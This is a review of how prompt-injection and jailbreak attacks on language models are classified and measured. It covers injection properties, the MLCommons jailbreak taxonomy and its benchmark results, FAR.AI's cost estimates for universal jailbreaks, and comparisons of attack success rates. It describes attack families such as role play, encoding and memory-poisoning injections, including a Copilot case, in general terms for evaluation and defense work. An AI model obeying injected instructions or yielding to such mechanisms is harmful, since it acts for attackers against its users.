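Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), most of them at Microsoft, argue in *The Devil is in the Context* against classifying text alone, because the same sentence can be an attack or a legitimate request. For example, a document might say to send the finished report to a certain address. If the user asked for a summary, the agent should treat that sentence as information, but if the user asked it to carry out the document's instructions, it should send the report.

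They therefore describe an indirect injection together with the user's task and the system, using nine yes-or-no properties:

- **The instruction:** whether the attacker splits it across several texts, whether a person could read it without decoding, and whether it waits for some condition.
- **The user's task:** whether the attack concerns the same topic, whether it changes the agent's actions or only their content, and whether it lets the agent finish the task correctly.
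- **The system:** whether it trusts the source, whether it shows the text to the user, and whether the attack aims to change the agent's memory or settings.

Each property has to make a difference to defenders. In one attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a document made the assistant save a malicious instruction in its memory, where it affected later conversations. A defense that limits what untrusted documents can make an agent do may stop a single bad action. But once the instruction is in memory, the agent may treat it as trusted, so the defender also has to control what the agent saves. PIAtlas's classes don't separate the one-off attack from the lasting one, because the two differ in what the attacker asks for.

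Chang and colleagues also tested whether these properties affect results. They took 40 attacks from AgentDojo that had all failed against a recent model, GPT-5.6-Luna, and rewrote each one so that it waited for a condition, stayed on the user's topic and altered only the content of an action. Seven of the 40 new versions succeeded. The sample is small, and because all three properties changed at once, the test can't show which one mattered. PIAtlas classifies waiting for a condition as a technique of instruction manipulation, but treats the other two properties as part of the goal.

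The nine properties also have gaps. They don't distinguish a false claim of authority from a fictional setting, though PIAtlas puts the two in different classes. Chang and colleagues don't claim to have listed every way injections differ.

The two sides largely disagree about what the categories should describe. There is little evidence so far that agents need new categories for the wording of attacks, since even the attack through a skill used an ordinary instruction. But agents clearly need new categories for choosing defenses, because a simple chatbot never needed protection against a lasting change to memory or a malicious file that the user has installed. Attacks through skills also don't fit the usual definition of prompt injection well, because the agent treats the attacker's text as trusted once the user installs the skill.

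## What must a taxonomy satisfy before attacks can be counted with it?

Counting attacks requires categories with clear boundaries, because someone has to decide whether each attack belongs in a category. Vaguer categories can still help an engineer think about defenses. MLCommons, the benchmark consortium, designed its taxonomy of jailbreaks for counting from the start and published it in February 2026 as version 0.7. The release supplied the categories and method for a later benchmark but no leaderboard, and MLCommons stressed in its announcement that it was not a benchmark release.

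### Six requirements

Maple and colleagues, who describe the taxonomy, include among the benchmarks they criticize MLCommons' own earlier version 0.5, which grouped attacks mostly under descriptive or improvised labels. Its users could see that a model became less safe under attack, but had trouble telling which kinds of manipulation had worked or whether a trick that worked for one hazard would work for another.

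Existing security frameworks are of little help here. Many sort attacks by the harm that could result, so an encoded request and a role-playing request can share a heading although they call for different defenses. Others sort by stage of development or by component, and put jailbreaks next to data poisoning although the two require completely different tests. Maple and colleagues derive six requirements for a taxonomy from these faults.

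| Requirement | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| 1. Cover only single prompts given to a finished model | Nobody can tell whether a failure came from the prompt, from poisoned training data or from a badly connected tool |
| 2. Sort first by mechanism, meaning how the prompt gets past the safeguards | A heading such as "policy evasion" mixes encoded requests with reworded ones and hides which defense failed |
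| 3. Put each attack in exactly one leaf | One attack counts several times, which inflates coverage and spoils comparisons between releases |
| 4. Divide each category by a single rule | Some divisions follow intent and others follow format, so a new attack may fit in two places |
| 5. Define each leaf by prompts that someone can run | A leaf such as "indirect reasoning abuse" sounds plausible, but nobody can build a test from it |
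| 6. Include all the major families of attack | The tests concentrate on role play and miss methods that cause many real failures |

Maple and colleagues check eight earlier taxonomies against this list. None meets more than three of the six requirements, while their own meets them all. This is unsurprising because they wrote the requirements for the job their taxonomy has to do. Taxonomies built for other jobs need different requirements. PIAtlas, for example, deliberately breaks the third by allowing several labels.

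The first requirement also limits which attacks anyone can count. The taxonomy excludes multi-turn attacks, instructions hidden in an email, and multilingual attacks, although the full wording of the sixth requirement lists translation as an example of a method to include.

Maple and colleagues also require the larger categories to keep their meaning and old attacks to stay where they are when new leaves are added for new attacks. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* shows how a revision can break a count. Version 1 of Cisco's taxonomy had separate objectives for jailbreaks and for the goal hijacking that covered prompt injection, and version 2 merges them. A company that counted jailbreaks under version 1 can't continue that count under version 2. It can combine its two old totals, but it must count any incident filed under both only once.

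### How MLCommons built the categories

The construction process has eleven stages. Maple and colleagues began by deciding the taxonomy's purpose, its users and the one property on which every division must be based, which they call the meta-characteristic. Their meta-characteristic is how an attacker manipulates a single prompt to make a model break its rules, so they cannot divide attacks by the attacker's motive or the type of harm.

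Next they chose to classify reusable kinds of attack instead of individual prompts, and searched academic databases and public code repositories for work from 2015 to 2025. They fixed the search terms in advance, removed duplicates, screened titles and abstracts, and read the remaining papers in full. This follows PRISMA, a standard procedure for literature reviews, and makes it harder to pick only convenient examples.

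A separate rule admits attacks that quickly become prominent, for instance through press coverage or uptake by security professionals. This keeps the taxonomy current but reintroduces some of the bias toward famous attacks that the project was meant to remove. The team limits this bias by recording these sources separately.

The third stage set the stopping rules before anyone had drafted a category. The team could stop only when a full round of sorting produced no new, split or merged categories. No two categories could describe the same mechanism, every leaf needed a real example, and every collected attack had to fit exactly one leaf. The team also had to judge that the taxonomy was small enough to use and that its distinctions made sense to people who test models. Without the requirement for real examples, a taxonomy can fill up with speculative categories.

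The team then chose to combine two ways of working and drafted the top of the hierarchy from existing knowledge. The draft had four families:

- **Perturbation:** the attacker changes the spelling or wording of a request but keeps its meaning.
- **Encoding abuse:** the attacker puts the request into another representation or a rigid format.
- **Overt carriers:** the attacker tries to override the rules in plain language, for example through role play.
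- **Composition and ordering:** the attacker relies on how the parts of the prompt are arranged.

To refine the draft, the team sorted each collected attack into it. If an attack fitted two leaves or none, they first tightened the definitions, and they split or merged categories only if that failed. After each change they sorted the whole collection again. They alternated between sorting attacks and checking whether the draft lacked any obvious kind of manipulation, and stopped when neither led to a change.

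Some attacks may still not fit any existing branch. Under the method, the team must then state what is new about the attack, look for others that use the same technique, and add a provisional branch. The team keeps the branch only if it explains something the old ones didn't. The method doesn't allow catch-all categories such as PIAtlas's default class.

In the last stages, the team gave each leaf a definition, inclusion and exclusion rules, and at least one example, then presented and evaluated the taxonomy. The finished version has eight categories and 17 leaves under the four families, and shows how prevalent each mechanism is in the collected evidence.

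The perturbation family shows how hard it is to follow such rules consistently. Maple and colleagues say an attack's place in the taxonomy should depend only on what a labeler can observe in the prompt. Yet they separate perturbations that an attacker edits by hand for one prompt from those made for reuse, usually through automated rewriting or long testing campaigns. Both groups include paraphrases, and someone who finds a reworded request in a chat log can't see whether a person or a program reworded it. MLCommons knows how its own test prompts were made because it generates them, but people who sort attacks from the field often won't know.

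### Where the method comes from

Much of this process comes from research on information systems, the study of how organizations use computers. Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, surveyed 73 papers that proposed taxonomies. Thirty of them didn't describe how the categories were chosen. The researchers wanted to replace intuition with a procedure, and *Taxonomy Research in Information Systems* (2019) credits them with the first such procedure in their field.

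Nickerson and colleagues drew on older work in biology and the social sciences. They introduced the meta-characteristic to stop people from collecting every property they can think of in the hope that a pattern will appear. For example, someone sorting computers for buyers who care about processing power should look at processors and memory, while someone sorting them by how people use them should look at the user interface. Neither taxonomy is more correct. Nickerson and colleagues aim only for useful taxonomies, and they admit that the surest test of usefulness is whether other people use them.

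They define a taxonomy *T* as a set of *n* dimensions, each with at least two characteristics:

*T* = {*Dᵢ*, *i* = 1, …, *n* | *Dᵢ* = {*Cᵢⱼ*, *j* = 1, …, *kᵢ*; *kᵢ* ≥ 2}}

Here *Dᵢ* is a dimension, or axis, and *Cᵢⱼ* is one of its *kᵢ* characteristics. Every object must have exactly one characteristic in each dimension, so the characteristics within a dimension can't overlap, and together they must cover every object.

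This definition allows an attack to have several labels, such as one for its mechanism, another for its route and a third for its goal. Even a multi-label scheme can satisfy the definition if each label becomes its own dimension with two characteristics, present and absent. PIAtlas's six classes would then be six dimensions. MLCommons chose a single hierarchy because it simplifies placement and reporting.

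The requirement for clear membership also comes from security research. Maple and colleagues point out that earlier taxonomies of adversarial machine learning (the study of attacks on systems that learn from data) require each attack to belong unambiguously to a class. If membership is ambiguous, testers can't compute a stable success rate for the class.

### Measuring whether labelers agree

A small example shows how researchers measure inter-annotator agreement. Suppose two people, A and B, sort 100 jailbreaks into role play and everything else.

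| | B: role play | B: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: role play** | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| **A: other** | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 of the 100 attacks, but they would have agreed on many even by guessing. If each put a random 30 percent of the attacks under role play, they would both choose role play for 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent and both choose "other" for 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent. That makes 58 percent agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

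κ = (*Pₒ* − *Pₑ*) / (1 − *Pₑ*) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

*Pₒ* is the observed agreement and *Pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 if the labelers always agree, 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that. Here the labelers achieved about half of the possible improvement over chance.

Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most when one category is much larger than the rest. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), two graders judged whether models' answers breached the rules. In one comparison they agreed on 92.5 percent of the answers, but kappa was 0.43 because nearly every answer was a refusal that both graders scored alike. In another they agreed on 86.7 percent, but kappa was higher, at 0.59.

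A single kappa can also hide large differences between categories. In *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026), six language models sorted prompts by the kind of cyberattack requested. Agreement was good for narrow categories such as keylogging and password cracking (kappa of at least 0.60) but lower for the broad category "malware" (0.37). The overall kappa was 0.053, which the paper attributes to the large number of categories and a strict way of counting. For a success rate in one category, that category's kappa is therefore more informative than the overall figure.

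It also matters what the labelers were asked to decide. *JailMeter* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.86 for three people who judged whether an answer fully satisfied a malicious request. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports a reliability of 0.88 for people who judged whether answers were unsafe. Neither figure shows whether people would put the same attack in the same leaf.

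MLCommons expects independent labelers who follow its rules to place the same attack in the same leaf. The stopping rules can't establish this, because the people who sorted the collection could also change the definitions whenever an attack was hard to place. A much better test would be to have people who had no part in writing the rules label attacks, especially attacks from outside the original collection.

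### How a vague edge changes a success rate

Suppose someone now runs the 100 jailbreaks against a model, and 30 of them succeed. The successes fall as follows.

| Attacks | Number | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Role play according to both labelers | 20 | 12 |
| Role play according to A only | 10 | 1 |
| Role play according to B only | 10 | 8 |
| Role play according to neither | 60 | 9 |

Labelers A and B each counted 30 role-playing attacks, and the model's answers were the same for both. Role play succeeded in 13 of 30 attempts (43 percent) by A's labels and in 20 of 30 (67 percent) by B's. If A had labeled last year's test and B this year's, the model would seem to have become much more vulnerable to role play.

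The overall success rate is 30 percent under either set of labels, so the problem doesn't show up in it. Testing more prompts wouldn't help, because a larger sample reduces random error, but the two labelers would still place the boundary between categories differently.

Labeling errors can mislead even when they aren't one-sided. If labelers confuse two categories at random, each category picks up attacks from the other, and the two measured success rates move closer together. A model with a serious weakness to encoded requests could then seem only slightly worse at resisting them than at resisting role play, and its developer might delay a needed fix.

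### One label or several?

The best argument for giving each attack one label is that the category totals then sum to the number of attempts, and testers can give every mechanism the same number of prompts. These properties suit a benchmark, which is a kind of experiment. MLCommons picks the attacks for its tests, so it can avoid the ones that are hardest to classify.

But real attacks usually combine several techniques, as the labeled competition entries and classroom conversations show. MLCommons assigns such an attack to the leaf of its dominant mechanism, but it isn't obvious how a labeler should identify that mechanism. If a prompt uses both a fictional character and altered spelling, and the character takes up most of the text, a labeler may well choose role play. The attack might have worked only because the spelling got it past a filter, and its success would then be counted under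 the wrong technique.

One could remove each part in turn and run the prompt again, but the result might differ between models because some may have filters that others lack. The attack's place in the taxonomy would then depend on the model under test.

If no mechanism clearly dominates, Maple and colleagues leave the attack out until a future version. This keeps the leaves distinct, but the omission is serious because combined attacks were the most successful in the experiments by Wei and colleagues. A developer could improve its model's results in every leaf while the model remained vulnerable to combined attacks. A benchmark that excludes mixed attacks should at least report how many there were.

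Giving each attack several labels describes this evidence better but makes the totals harder to use. In the Italian challenge, the counts that Giarrusso and colleagues give for their nine categories add up to 2,457 conversations and 330 successes, but there were only 1,364 conversations and 185 successes. The success rate for impersonation includes the effect of whatever else the students combined with it. Many conversations belong to two or more families, so comparing two families partly compares the same conversations with themselves.

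Treating each combination of labels as a separate category would make the totals add up again, but the number of categories grows very quickly with the number of labels. PIAtlas's six classes allow 63 combinations. The 17 leaves of the MLCommons taxonomy would allow 131,071, nearly all of them empty.

Recording every mechanism is safer for attacks collected in the field. A researcher can later apply a rule that picks one label per attack, so that the category totals add up to the number of attacks. If only the dominant label was recorded, the others can't be recovered without going back to the text, which may no longer be available. A single label is easier to defend for a benchmark that builds its own prompts, as long as nobody takes its categories for a description of what attackers do.

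### What outsiders can check

MLCommons publishes its definitions and placement rules but describes attacks only in general terms. It withholds the exact prompts, reusable templates, settings and code, partly because they would help attackers and partly to stop developers from training their models on the test. A model trained that way could learn to refuse the benchmark's prompts and remain just as vulnerable to others of the same kind.

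*JailbreakBench* (2024) follows the opposite policy and archives the attack prompts so that anyone can repeat a test and compare new attacks with old ones. An outsider who doubts a label or a result can look at the text. The drawback is that attackers and developers can read it too.

Under the MLCommons policy, an outsider can read the definition of a leaf but can't check whether the prompts tested under it belong there. Readers of the version 1.0 report know that each of the eight categories has at least one attack, but not which attacks. They can't have a second group label the prompts and calculate kappa, and they can't tell whether an attack did poorly because models resist it or because someone implemented it badly.

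Controlled access is supposed to fill this gap. In the version 1.0 report, Maple and colleagues say that MLCommons keeps the full set of attacks, prompts, answers, human labels and scores for authorized auditors and trusted researchers. They suggest secure archives, confidential appendices and third-party verification, and argue that a developer's own assurances aren't enough. By October 2026, one member organization had used this access to review the attack implementations. Its review is a useful check on the code, but a consortium member is not fully independent. The arrangement will be more convincing once reviewers with no stake in the benchmark have examined the prompts and published their findings.

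The policy also leaves one of the original complaints partly unresolved. Users of version 0.5 couldn't tell which mechanisms a particular model resisted. The taxonomy was meant to change that, but the version 1.0 report gives results for each category of attack only as averages across all the models. Maple and colleagues plan to publish results for individual models once they can attach reliable margins of error. Waiting is reasonable because they consider every publication irreversible, but for now a company choosing between two models can't compare their resistance to, say, role play.

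Outsiders can test the placement rules without any of the secret material, because the rules and several large collections of jailbreaks are public. Two independent groups could sort the same few hundred public prompts and report kappa for each leaf and how many prompts they had to set aside.

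## How do categories become benchmark scores?

Rules for sorting attacks don't produce a score on their own. Testers also have to choose the categories, pick attacks from each, run them against a system, judge the answers and combine the results. The last step is usually a weighted average. If a share *wₖ* of the attacks comes from category *k*, and attacks in that category succeed against a system at the rate *pₖ*, the overall attack success rate (ASR) is

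ASR = *w₁p₁* + *w₂p₂* + … + *wₙpₙ*

where the weights *w₁* to *wₙ* add up to 1. The success rates depend on the system, but the weights depend on the testers. If they run ten role-playing attacks for every encoded one, role play gets ten times the weight, even if nobody intended that.

### Version 0.5 and the resilience gap

Some systems answer harmful requests even when nobody attacks them, so the success rate under attack includes failures that would have happened anyway. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, therefore tested each system twice for version 0.5 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark. They sent 1,200 plain requests from the consortium's safety benchmark, then rewrote every request with each of their attacks and sent the results to the same system. The resilience gap is the difference:

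resilience gap = share of safe answers without attack − share of safe answers under attack

MLCommons reports that all 39 text systems did worse under jailbreak attacks. On average, the share of safe answers fell from 79.9 to 60.1 percent.

That is true of the scores but not of the grades that MLCommons also gives each system. The five grades run from Poor to Excellent and depend mostly on how a system's share of unsafe answers compares with that of a reference system. Under attack, four systems kept their grade, 29 dropped one grade and six dropped two. A system can get much worse without losing its grade because the grades are broad. "Good", for example, covers rates from half to one and a half times the reference system's.

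Two of the attacks greatly reduced the share of safe answers, while the weakest had almost no effect. For all but one attack, at least one system answered more safely with the attack than without it. Goel and colleagues weighted all attacks equally and note that the weak ones dampen the effect of the strong ones. Adding more weak attacks would therefore have made the 39 systems look more resilient. They conclude that testers should choose attacks that represent those made in actual use, but they offer no measurements of such use.

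A single language model judged the answers. On a sample with human labels, it rated 17.1 percent of the unsafe answers as safe and 29.7 percent of the safe ones as unsafe. MLCommons warned that these error rates made the benchmark unsuitable for high-stakes decisions and published the results without naming the systems.

### Why version 0.7 had no scores

Those error rates were averages over all the attacks, so they can hide frequent errors on particular kinds of attack. Some attacks make a model answer in code, in a story or in a rigid format, and a judge that is accurate on ordinary prose may misclassify such answers. If a judge misses half of the unsafe answers written in code but very few others, a system that is weak against encoded requests will look safer than it is, while the judge's average accuracy still looks good.

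When Maple and colleagues released version 0.7 in February 2026, they had not checked the judge separately for each kind of attack. They wrote that publishing comparative results without this check could mislead readers, so they published only the taxonomy and the method. They said they expected to assess the judge's reliability for each family of attacks in the next benchmark.

Version 1.0, published in October 2026, contains scores but no such assessment. Maple and colleagues report the judge's error rates only as overall averages and acknowledge that the errors may vary between attacks. As far as outsiders can tell, the main reason for withholding scores in February therefore still applied in October.

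### What version 1.0 tested

The team implemented twelve attacks, with at least one from each of the taxonomy's eight categories. They then dropped the only attack in the category "content framing and deception" because of a limitation in the judge, which left eleven attacks in seven categories. Each attack supplied roughly an eleventh of the answers, so categories with more attacks had more influence on the overall result.

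For each attack, the team tried several documented versions on about 15 practice requests and kept the ones that succeeded most often. The results therefore apply to well-tuned versions of known attacks, which may work better than what an ordinary user would type.

The requests came from the public part of the safety benchmark, with 24 for each of eleven hazards. A request was eligible if it drew unsafe answers from at least two of twelve trial systems. The team ranked the eligible requests by how many systems had answered safely, and two reviewers chose from the top of the list. This selection leaves room for an attack to increase the number of unsafe answers, but it also means the 264 requests are not a random sample of harmful requests.

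All eight systems were open-weight models, which anyone can download. The team chose them by number of downloads from one hosting company's catalog, with at most one per vendor in each of two size classes. The smaller ones were Gemma 3N E4B, LFM2-24B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The larger ones were DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7. The team lost two more systems when the hosting company changed its catalog. The benchmark doesn't yet cover closed models such as Claude.

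The judge was a group of language models that worked in steps. It looked for a refusal, decoded the answer if necessary, and then gave two scores from 0 to 2. One measured how far the answer presented the harmful behavior as acceptable, and the other how much practical help it gave. For nine of the hazards, a 2 on either score meant the answer was labeled unsafe. For privacy and sexual content, only the score for practical help counted.

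### What version 1.0 found

The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08 percent without an attack to 18.65 percent under attack, a resilience gap of 7.57 percentage points.

| Hazard | Resilience gap (points) | Unsafe without attack | Unsafe under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 15.11 | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 14.20 | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Non-violent crimes | 11.59 | 8.85% | 20.45% |
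| Sex-related crimes | 9.58 | 7.29% | 16.87% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 9.57 | 5.21% | 14.78% |
| Intellectual property | 8.60 | 14.06% | 22.66% |
| Defamation | 8.29 | 11.46% | 19.74% |
| Hate | 4.08 | 17.71% | 21.79% |
| Privacy | 2.89 | 17.71% | 20.60% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 1.99 | 14.06% | 16.05% |
| Sexual content | −2.64 | 20.31% | 17.67% |

The gaps were largest for the two hazards that systems handled best without an attack. Maple and colleagues explain that these hazards have the most refusals for an attack to overcome. But the figures without an attack rest on small samples. Eight systems each answered 24 requests per hazard, for a total of 192 answers, so the 1.56 percent figure for violent crimes represents three unsafe answers.

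The differences between attack categories were larger. Role play and templates produced unsafe answers 35.7 percent of the time, and attacks that wrap the request in a rigid format did so 32.8 percent. Encoding, direct attempts to override the rules and both kinds of small textual changes had rates between 12.0 and 14.9 percent, barely above the rate without any attack. Weaker models often can't read encoded requests, so the low rate for encoding may not reflect good safety training.

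Few of the systems had a gap close to the average of 7.57 points. The three smaller ones averaged about 21 points, which implies that the five larger ones averaged roughly zero. Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. They may have recognized the jailbreaks and refused, failed to understand the rewritten requests, or given disguised answers that the judge couldn't read. Maple and colleagues say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

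They also call the difference between small and large systems preliminary, and it does depend on the size cutoff. Only models below 31 billion parameters counted as small, so Gemma 4 31B, right at the cutoff, counted as large. Moving it to the smaller class would have reduced that class's average gap to below 16 points. The result for Qwen may also be too high, because the team used the same model to create one of the attacks and to choose between attack versions.

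The judge is the most serious limitation. On 859 answers with human labels, it passed 16.4 percent of the unsafe answers and flagged 37.9 percent of the safe ones. The second figure can't hold across the benchmark, because the judge would then have flagged at least 37.9 percent of all answers, and it flagged only 18.65 percent under attack. The labeled sample must therefore have been quite different from the benchmark answers, and the judge's error rate on those is unknown. The sample also contained no examples of two of the attacks.

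The average gap fell from 19.8 points in version 0.5 to 7.57 in version 1.0, but the systems, requests, attacks and judge all changed between versions, so the drop is not evidence that models became safer.

### Measuring the cost of an attack instead

An average success rate is of little use for judging the risk from an attacker who needs only one method that works. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, estimated how much it would cost to find such a method. Its July 2026 report, *AI Security Leaderboard*, starts from 67 techniques. Most are adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums, and FAR.AI developed a few itself. FAR.AI built a large number of test attacks from these techniques and didn't score models by category.

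The testers wrote 360 attacker goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on at least 75 percent of the goals in a domain. They ran 1,000 randomly generated attacks and 500 chosen by an experienced red teamer against four flagship models. They tested each attack on a few goals first and ran only the promising ones on the full set.

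| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

These counts include every attack that was universal in at least one domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the cost difference at more than a hundredfold, but the figures come from two different calculations. For Grok and Gemini, the cost is the amount spent on testing divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. This can't be calculated for the other two models, so FAR.AI used a statistical lower limit on what an attacker would have to spend if a universal jailbreak exists.

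FAR.AI also estimated all four costs using the same model of an attacker, who tests cheaply first and stops at the first success. The median cost across the five domains was then $164 for Grok, $393 for Gemini and more than $14,200 for the two strongest models. That is still at least 87 times the cost for Grok, which hardly weakens the conclusion.

The lower limit also depends on how extensively FAR.AI searched. Under its formula, finding nothing in a search twice as large would roughly double the limit. All the costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than as prices. FAR.AI also left out methods that adapt to a model's answers, which a more capable attacker might use.

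The headline figures don't show that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had universal jailbreaks in four of the five domains, but not in biology. The biology result is hard to reconcile with the announcement's claim that an attack developed for $58 got harmful information out of Grok in every domain.

FAR.AI's automated judge missed 23.6 percent of the successful attacks in a sample of 600 answers with human labels, but counted only 2.3 percent of the failures as successes. This is the opposite kind of error from the one in the MLCommons benchmark, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are more likely to be too low than too high. The judge didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

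FAR.AI tests only whether someone could find one attack that works, so it doesn't need to know how common each technique is among real attackers. But its results depend on which attacks the testers try. About 6 percent of the random attacks on Grok were universal, compared with 77 percent of the expert's, though both sets drew on the same techniques. The models' ranking stayed the same because the differences between them were so large.

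### How the mix of attacks can reverse a ranking

When two systems have similar overall safety but different weaknesses, the mix of attacks can determine which one looks safer. In this invented example, systems A and B have fixed attack success rates in three categories.

| Category | Attacks that succeed on A | Attacks that succeed on B |
|---|---|---|
| Role play | 10% | 40% |
| Encoding | 50% | 10% |
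| Persuasion | 20% | 20% |

Two testers each run 100 attacks. The first uses mostly role play, and the second uses mostly encoding.

| Mix of attacks | Successes on A | Successes on B | Safer system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 role play, 20 encoding, 20 persuasion | 6 + 10 + 4 = 20 | 24 + 2 + 4 = 30 | A |
| 20 role play, 60 encoding, 20 persuasion | 2 + 30 + 4 = 36 | 8 + 6 + 4 = 18 | B |

Both testers are right about the attacks they ran. Running 10,000 attacks in the same proportions wouldn't settle their disagreement, because each category's weight in the score would stay the same.

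When every category has the same weight, the result depends on how finely the taxonomy divides attacks. With three categories, B looks safer, with an average success rate of 23.3 percent compared with 26.7 percent for A. Suppose the taxonomy instead splits role play into two categories, say fictional characters and fictional worlds, and A and B each keep their original role play success rate in both. The average over four categories is then 22.5 percent for A and 27.5 percent for B, so A looks safer. Weighting every attack equally, as in version 0.5, has a similar problem, because the result depends on how many attacks of each kind the testers included.

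You can rank A and B without exact weights. Persuasion works equally well on both, so its weight doesn't affect the order. Role-playing attacks are 30 percentage points less likely to succeed on A than on B, and encoded attacks are 40 points more likely. A is therefore safer if role-playing attacks outnumber encoded ones by more than four to three, and B is safer if the ratio is lower.

### Where could the weights come from?

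The field evidence conflicts even on this much simpler question. In the Italian classroom challenge, impersonation and fiction were five times as common as encoding and other disguises, which would make A safer. But in the labeled sample from the email competition, disguised text was far more common than fictional scenarios, which would make B safer.

The categories in these two collections only roughly match those in the example, but the bigger difference is in what the attackers were doing. The students mostly tried to jailbreak a small chatbot, while the competitors tried to get instructions past defenses they knew about. Neither group is a good substitute for the people who will attack a particular company's product.

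Good weights would require a count of attempts, including failed ones, against similar systems over a known period. The public sources can't supply this count because interviews don't show how many people use a method, and most prompt collections and incident records leave out failed attempts.

The MLCommons taxonomy gives a prevalence figure for each mechanism. Maple and colleagues explain that these figures measure how often a mechanism appears in the sources they used to build the taxonomy. If testers used the figures as weights in a benchmark score, the score would mostly measure resistance to the attacks that people write about.

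The companies that run the models are in the best position to measure how common each category of attack is, since their records include failed attempts as well as successful ones. A provider could label a random sample of its conversations and publish the share of attacks in each category without publishing any prompts. The labeling would still miss some disguised attacks, and the figures might not apply to another company's users.

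Frequencies also change when attackers learn what works. If users discovered that half of all encoded requests succeed on system A, many would switch from role play to encoding, and last year's weights would make A look safer than it is. Weights based on frequency are therefore most useful for estimating how often ordinary users' attempts will succeed. For a determined attacker who can try everything, the category where a system fails most often matters more. By that measure, B is safer than A, because its highest attack success rate is 40 percent and A's is 50 percent.

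Testers should publish each system's results by category because no single set of weights suits every purpose. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) suggests that organizations publish attack success rates by family of strategies with every model release. Readers could then choose weights that fit their product. If one system did at least as well as another in every category, no choice of weights could give it a worse overall score.

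The version 1.0 report gives category results only as averages over several systems, which don't serve this purpose. Averaging A and B gives 25 percent for role play and 30 percent for encoding, which hides that A and B have opposite weaknesses. Testers who also want to publish an overall score could calculate it under several plausible mixes, such as one based on the classroom challenge and one based on the email competition, and show whether the ranking changes.

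## When can two attack success rates be compared?

An attack that succeeds on 65 percent of its goals in tests may not be better than one that succeeds on 40 percent. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) argues that published success rates often can't show which attack is better, because they measure different things or measure them badly.

Survival rates in medical trials offer a parallel to attack success rates. Doctors use the survival rate among a trial's patients to estimate the rate among future patients. If a trial measured survival after two years for a new treatment and after three years for the old one, the two rates would not be comparable, and recruiting more patients wouldn't help.

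An attack success rate is also an estimate, in this case of the probability that an attack will achieve its goal. Testers have to specify three things to define that probability:

- **The success criterion:** which outputs count as a failure of the system.
- **The distribution of goals:** which harmful requests the attacker makes, and in what proportions.
- **The conditions:** what the attacker knows, can access and can spend, including the number of tries.

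Chouldechova and colleagues call this specification a probabilistic threat model. They set two conditions for comparing success rates. The probabilities that the rates estimate must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each estimate must be sound (measurement validity).

### From a concept to a number

Social scientists have long measured things they can't observe directly, such as democracy or the health of an economy. They split the work into stages, which Chouldechova and colleagues apply to jailbreaks.

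| Stage | Toxic speech in a British search service | A jailbreak test |
|---|---|---|
| Broad concept | Toxic speech, in all the senses people give it | Safety |
| Definition | A list of language patterns that promote violence | The success criterion, goals and conditions |
| Instrument | A model trained to find those patterns | A judge, a set of requests and a procedure |
| Measurement | The number of patterns in each conversation | The attack success rate |

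Mistakes can enter between any two stages. A definition of toxic speech written for the United States may fit Britain poorly, even if testers apply it accurately. A definition can also be precise but useless. If testers defined a harmful answer as one that contains the word "hibiscus", they could measure it perfectly, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

Chouldechova and colleagues think that most jailbreak studies start at the third stage. Researchers choose some requests and a judge, then report a rate without making clear what it measures.

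Using the same test twice doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because a benchmark no longer measures what it did before if a developer trains a new model on its questions. Different tests can give comparable results if they share a definition of what they measure. For example, someone measuring toxic speech in Canada needs separate procedures for English and French but can use one definition for both.

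### One try or 392

In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that their attack succeeded on 89 percent of requests against a Llama 2 model, compared with 31 percent for GCG, the program that searches for effective strings of characters. Their attack leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model chooses its words. For each request, they collected eight answers under each of 49 settings, or 392 in total, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. They generated one answer per request for GCG.

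If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

A request with a 1 percent chance of success on each try has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Neither published rate is false, and an attacker who can ask 392 times may care about the higher one. But the rates estimate different probabilities, so they can't show which attack is more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would have given GCG 392 chances too, using the strings it had already tried during its search.

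A repeat of the experiment on Llama 2 chat models collected 49 answers to each of 100 requests under every setting. Under nearly all the settings, about 20 percent of the larger model's individual answers were successes for the attack. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose steeply as the settings made the output more random. Most of the attack's apparent strength therefore came from the number of tries.

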